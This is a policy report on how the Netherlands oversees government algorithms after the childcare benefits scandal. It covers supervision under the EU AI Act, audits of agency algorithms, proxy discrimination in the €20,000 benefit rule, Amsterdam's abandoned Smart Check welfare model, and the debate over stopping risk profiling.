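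For the benefits model, such a discussion would have brought together Deloitte's developers, the office's managers and its lawyers before the pilot. They would have had to explain why the model needed nationality and what happened to a parent after a high score. The second question would have been more valuable, because those parents could have their advances withheld and be told to repay everything. The assessment doesn't prescribe an outcome, though. The benefits office put its model together over a long weekend, and a team in that much of a hurry can fill in the answers and carry on.

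Agencies may also skip the IAMA, although the interior ministry recommends it and encourages them to publish the results in the register. The ministry planned to distribute a new version in early 2026 and promised to tell parliament before the end of that year whether it would make human rights assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm.

### Who should supervise algorithms?

The House had voted down Snels and Kat's modest request, but the next coalition funded an algorithm supervisor. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) took on that role in January 2023. In its response to Mission AI, the cabinet also promised the AP a permanently higher budget for enforcing privacy law in the digital domain, but named no amount.

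A separate directorate within the AP coordinates the supervision of algorithms that endanger fundamental rights. It monitors risks, shares knowledge and helps regulators work together. This role does not allow it to impose fines. To stop or punish an agency, the AP must use data protection law, as it did with the benefits office. That law covers only algorithms that process personal data.

The WRR had advised otherwise. In Mission AI, Prins and colleagues considered it too early for a dedicated AI supervisor and preferred their coordination centre, with ministers taking the political decisions. Their comparison with electricity fits this caution, since no single regulator oversees everything that runs on electric power. The trade site Techzine published a more pointed objection, that each sector should have its own supervision of algorithms and that the AP should not be given the task. Techzine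 filed the article under the WRR, which suggests a link with the council but does not establish who made the argument.

The argument for supervision by sector is that inspectors know their field and are familiar to the organisations they supervise. A health inspector understands what a wrong diagnosis does to a patient, and a hospital already knows whom to call. If a machine contains AI, its manufacturer would rather deal with one inspectorate than two. But many uses of algorithms have no obvious sector regulator. The benefits office, for example, had no inspectorate of its own during the scandal, and the AP investigated its model. Supervision by sector would also require several bodies to extend their powers and recruit scarce experts, and they might interpret the same rule differently.

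The EU's AI Act forced the government to choose, because every member state has to appoint authorities to enforce it. State secretary Willemijn Aerdts presented the cabinet's plan in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). It is a compromise that divides enforcement among ten authorities. Existing regulators keep products, infrastructure and finance, while the AP gets most of the other areas. The AP and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) are to coordinate their work. The plan is based on advice these two wrote after consulting the other regulators.

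The plan includes one concession to people who doubt whether a privacy regulator should supervise AI. Within the AP, supervision of AI will be independent of privacy supervision and have equal standing. One member of the board will be responsible for AI supervision and must consent to every decision under the AI Act.

Parliament was not yet convinced. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the VVD asked why the cabinet wanted to spread supervision at all, and the CDA feared fragmentation but also wondered whether the AP could cope with so many tasks. Several parties asked about funding. Aerdts had written that the regulators were still working out the costs and might have to shift funds from existing work. Members were asking much the same question as Snels and Kat, five years after the house had rejected a review of the AP's capacity.

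### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act comes closest to the legal framework that Azarkan had requested, although it is a European law. According to the law site Conventus Law, the draft Dutch implementing act adds no national requirements to it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Developers have to examine the training data for possible bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. A public authority that uses such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, register its use in an EU database and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

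Much of this was missing at the benefits office. The fundamental rights assessment resembles the IAMA, so something similar becomes compulsory for high-risk systems whatever the Dutch ministry decides. The Act also bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile. A model that looks for incorrect applications seems to fall outside this ban, but the benefits office came closer to the banned practice when it began using its error scores against fraud.

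The Act applies only to AI systems. The self-learning risk classification model would very probably have counted as one, but the €20,000 rule, a simple threshold, would not have. The Act also does not regulate how much an agency may reclaim when a signature is missing.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but public authorities had until August 2030 for systems they were already using and did not substantially change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which the cabinet assessed in a paper for the Tweede Kamer. The proposed new date was 2 December 2027, according to Agent Liability (2026), an online guide for companies written before any decision on the proposal. In April 2026 Aerdts also expected the negotiations to push the dates back. A benefits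 agency with a new model may therefore have to meet these requirements from August 2026 or more than a year later.

A chart of the cabinet's plan, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), assigns the AP supervision of benefits, law enforcement and nearly all banned practices. The AP gets these powers only once the Dutch implementing act takes effect. In April 2026 that act was a draft open for public comment. It still had to go back to the cabinet, to the Council of State for advice and through both houses of parliament, and the cabinet had to find the money before it could submit the bill. These steps were unlikely to be completed before the end of 2026. The cabinet knowingly accepted the delay so that it could design the system carefully. The bans already bind Dutch agencies directly, but until the act takes effect, the AP can act against a benefits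 agency that breaks one only under data protection law.

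## Do the new controls work in practice?

In 2022 the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the independent auditor of Dutch central government, tested nine government algorithms and failed six. This was before the algorithm register went online and before the AP began coordinating the supervision of algorithms, so the results give a rough baseline.

For the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors picked algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or companies, and seemed most likely to go wrong. They also wanted a range of policy fields and techniques. Because the selection favoured risky algorithms, they warned against drawing conclusions about government as a whole.

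The auditors examined management and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical questions in all four areas. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed | |
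| Inlichtingenbureau | Sends municipalities signals for welfare checks | Passed | |
| Enterprise agency (RVO) | Scores applications for pandemic support | Failed | IT management |
| Benefits office | Helps assess housing benefit applications | Failed | IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed | Several, including no privacy assessment |
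| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreigners | Failed | Several, including poor control of outsourced work |
| Identity data agency (RvIG) | Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed | Several, including no privacy assessment |

Because of poor IT management, the benefits office could not show who was able to open the data or change the algorithm. The identity data agency had outsourced its photo checker without clear agreements and could no longer tell whether the software worked as intended. Most of the organisations did not check for bias and did not routinely have the expertise to do so.

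Three of the nine audited algorithms passed, which shows that an agency can meet the standard, at least with simple technology. Two of the three exchange data and the third is a decision tree. None of the nine was a self-learning model that scores individuals, because the benefits office had already switched off its own. We can therefore learn little from the audit about the kind of system involved in the scandal.

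### Help that fraud investigators could read

In May 2025 the Court of Audit criticised another algorithm at the benefits office, this one meant to help parents. Since 2022 the office has used Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The office offers them a personal counsellor, who helps them report changes in their pay or living situation on time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, and the office had found the great majority of them through the algorithm.

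The idea is good because the office still pays in advance, so a parent who reports a pay rise late builds up a debt. But colleagues who look for abuse could read the counsellors' notes. The Court of Audit feared that the office might use what parents said for supervision or to fight fraud. A mother who tells her counsellor that she forgot to report a new partner could be giving evidence against herself. Something similar happened with the old risk model, when its scores for likely errors reached the fraud teams.

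On 5 December 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the office was still using the algorithm, which still had serious flaws, and had not registered it. The news agency ANP's summary, published in Dagblad010 as *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), includes no reply from the office and does not make clear whether fraud staff can still read the notes.

The office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, has its own framework that requires staff to record the choices and safeguards behind each selection instrument, even where the law does not. Parents cannot consult these internal records as they could a register entry. In this case an outside auditor found the problem, but a year and a half later the algorithm was still in use and still missing from the register.

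Missing entries are common. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) rates nine aspects of how well the Netherlands controls algorithms in government and companies. In February 2026, four of them got the lowest mark, "insufficient progress", up from two the previous summer. One was registration, which is rarely compulsory. Another was learning from incidents, because they often remain hidden. The two new ones were supervisors' powers and the technical standards for AI, which an individual agency can do little about.

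The AP also found that the organisations furthest ahead on transparency are often public bodies. It still asked for the quick introduction of a legal duty for public bodies to register their algorithms.

### How a rule without nationality selects by nationality

After the scandal, parliament concentrated on removing nationality from risk models. This can achieve little with rules like the benefits office's "high benefit, high risk" rule, HotHor, whose only criterion is a childcare benefit above €20,000 a year.

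The office's answers to an advisory committee, *Beantwoording vragen Commissie AUT t.b.v. eindadvies* (2019), give separate figures for the people this rule selected:

| Characteristic | Selected by HotHor | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| Household income below €20,000 | 32.8% | 7.3% |
| Single | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| At least three children in care | 36.7% | 6.0% |
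| At least 200 hours of day care | 30.3% | 1.1% |

If the rule selects only a small share of all applicants, these figures imply that it is about three times as likely to select someone without Dutch nationality as someone with it. The thousand highest scores in the risk model were even more skewed, with 21.2% belonging to people without Dutch nationality. But HotHor never used nationality, while the risk model may still have been using it at the time of those runs, for which the answers give no dates.

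If foreign parents more often have low incomes, large families or long hours of care, more of them will exceed the €20,000 threshold. The threshold then acts as a proxy for nationality, whether or not anyone intended it. Deleting nationality from the office's files would not change who is selected, and would make the pattern harder to see.

The rule still has a sensible defence, because a large advance can turn into a large debt. The office said these checks were a service to parents, since contact before payment could prevent a repayment afterwards. A phone call is also much easier to justify than stopping payments for months.

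The office has since examined the rule for bias, and wrote to parliament about it on 7 December 2026. Dienst Toeslagen's *Onderzoek HotHor bias* (2026) stresses equal treatment, but adds that staff have to judge whether an application is correct or needs more information. The 2019 figures are not enough to judge whether the rule is fair, because that depends on how often the checks found a real error in each group and what happened to the families in the meantime.

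### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam went further than the national rules required. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers selected them at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to bother fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

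Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. They describe the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose a type of self-learning model whose predictions are relatively easy to follow. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes.

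The city did a human rights assessment, entered Smart Check in the algorithm register, and consulted its data protection officer and Deloitte, the firm that had built the benefits office's model. Although all the experts approved, a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the whole project. It wrote that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

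The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Its test of fairness was that people from different groups should face wrongful investigation at similar rates. It applied the same test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do:

| Selection by | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants; men |
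| Corrected model | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants |
| Corrected model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals; women; applicants with children |

Under the first model, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality. The model had no data on nationality, so the difference must have come through the 15 characteristics it did have.

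To correct this, the team changed how much each training example counted. Applications with serious errors counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. This weakened whatever link the model had learned between errors and traits common among non-Western applicants. Internal tests then showed equal treatment by nationality and a 20% gain in accuracy.

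The pilot on real applications began in March 2023, and a caseworker reviewed the same files. Over nearly 1,600 applications, Smart Check flagged more people than the city had wanted and was no better than the caseworkers at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed. In November the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project manager would have liked another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

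Nobody has established why the bias reversed. A likely reason is that the training data covered people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot involved new applicants. An adjustment that balances the errors in one population may overcorrect in another. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot had so few applications.

Leaving out protected variables and postcodes was not enough to prevent bias. Testing worked better, since it revealed the bias both times and gave the city a reason to stop. But a test on old data had suggested that the correction worked, and only a trial on live applications showed that it did not hold. These tests also required data on people's nationality, so a government that refuses to process such data for any purpose cannot find this kind of bias.

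Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made the more basic objection that a model can treat Dutch and foreign applicants equally on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one part of town. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Dividing applicants by nationality (Dutch or foreign), sex and whether they have children already makes eight groups. If 1,600 applications divide evenly, each group has about 200 people, and only a fraction of those will have been wrongly flagged.

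De Zwart concluded that the city should not build such a model at all. Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

### Should the government stop profiling?

A report by the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The government set up this advisory body in 2022, in the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal. The commission published the profiling report on 7 May 2026 and its final report on 8 June, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026).

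The advice in the final report goes beyond fraud. The commission wants government to stop using data-driven profiling in its tasks and services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. It argues that postcode, education and income can act as proxies, so an agency that filters people by them can easily end up making a distinction that the law forbids. One of its examples is DUO, the student finance agency, which checked whether students with a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. Students with a non-European migration background were over-represented in those checks, according to TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026).

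Amnesty wants a legal ban on risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to voluntarily stop using them until there is one, Van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026), an article for the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur.

The agencies reply that they need some way to choose which cases to check. The benefits office expects to pay 8.3 million benefits in 2026, and in the letter *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) the state secretary calls a full check of every childcare application unrealistic. Staff manually check a selection of the cases in which no other data confirm that the parents work. The state secretary writes that a foreign element in an application plays no role "in itself", but also that automatic confirmation succeeds less often for such applications, so they probably become candidates for a manual check more often, which illustrates the commission's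 point.

Still, stopping the use of risk models has drawbacks. The Court of Audit pointed out that without the old model, the benefits office needed more people to check applications. In the pandemic support scheme, targeting also helped applicants. Entrepreneurs whom the model rated as low-risk received their money within five days, and the agency refused no application until an official had reviewed it. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what people applied for and what they got, so it could not show that its decisions were right. An agency that defends targeted checks as efficient should at least know whether they find more errors than random checks would.

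The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), an interview published in May, suggests why agencies persist without such evidence. Politicians press them to tackle fraud, large benefit systems are hard to manage, and many people believe that technology improves government.

A random sample could show whether a risk profile works. The agency would pick some applications at random, check them as thoroughly as those the profile selected, and compare the results. For example, suppose it found errors in 12% of the profile's cases and 11% of the random ones. The profile would then be barely better than random selection, and the agency could drop it.

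A random sample also breaks the feedback loop between past suspicions and new checks, because its cases do not depend on whom an agency suspected before. In an example from the Algemene Rekenkamer, an agency has cracked down on people who secretly live together, and most of the offenders in its files are women. A model trained on those files directs investigators to women, so they find more female offenders.

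Random checks have drawbacks too. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a thousand random checks find about thirty frauds and trouble 970 people who did not commit any. Detecting small differences between groups also takes large samples. By the usual statistical standards, an agency would have to check more than 5,000 people in each of two groups to tell a fraud rate of 3% from one of 4%. A large national agency could spread these checks over several years, but most municipalities could not. Selecting people at random also does not ensure that they are treated fairly afterwards. Under the old all-or-nothing approach, random checks would still have ruined families.

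Read literally, the commission's advice of a complete halt would also end Persoonlijk begeleiden, a drawback that the debate about fraud tends to hide. Without it, most of the 1,800 parents who accepted help might never have heard from the office. It makes more sense to judge a profile by what happens to the people it selects, with a strong presumption against any that can delay or stop a payment. An offer of help that parents can refuse is easier to defend, provided fraud investigators cannot see what the parents say.

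Some useful checks do not require profiling. The benefits office now adjusts childcare benefits during the year when reliable data from a day-care provider show that a family's advance is too high. Parents have three weeks to block the change. For just over 100 people whose results the office could isolate, the adjusted data matched the data in the final award. The office expects to send between 5,500 and 9,000 letters about these adjustments in 2026. The method compares a family's application with that family's day-care records, so it does not depend on how other people with similar characteristics behaved.

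De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The benefits office already does something similar on a small scale. Every week it uses its app to notify about 2,500 people who receive housing benefit that they may also qualify for healthcare benefit, and about 400 of them log in to the application portal.

The government has not yet settled the argument. On the day of the commission's final report, interior minister Pieter Heerma asked public bodies to volunteer for a test the commission had designed to detect discrimination risks, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). Four months later, he was still discussing the timetable for the cabinet's response in his progress letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).
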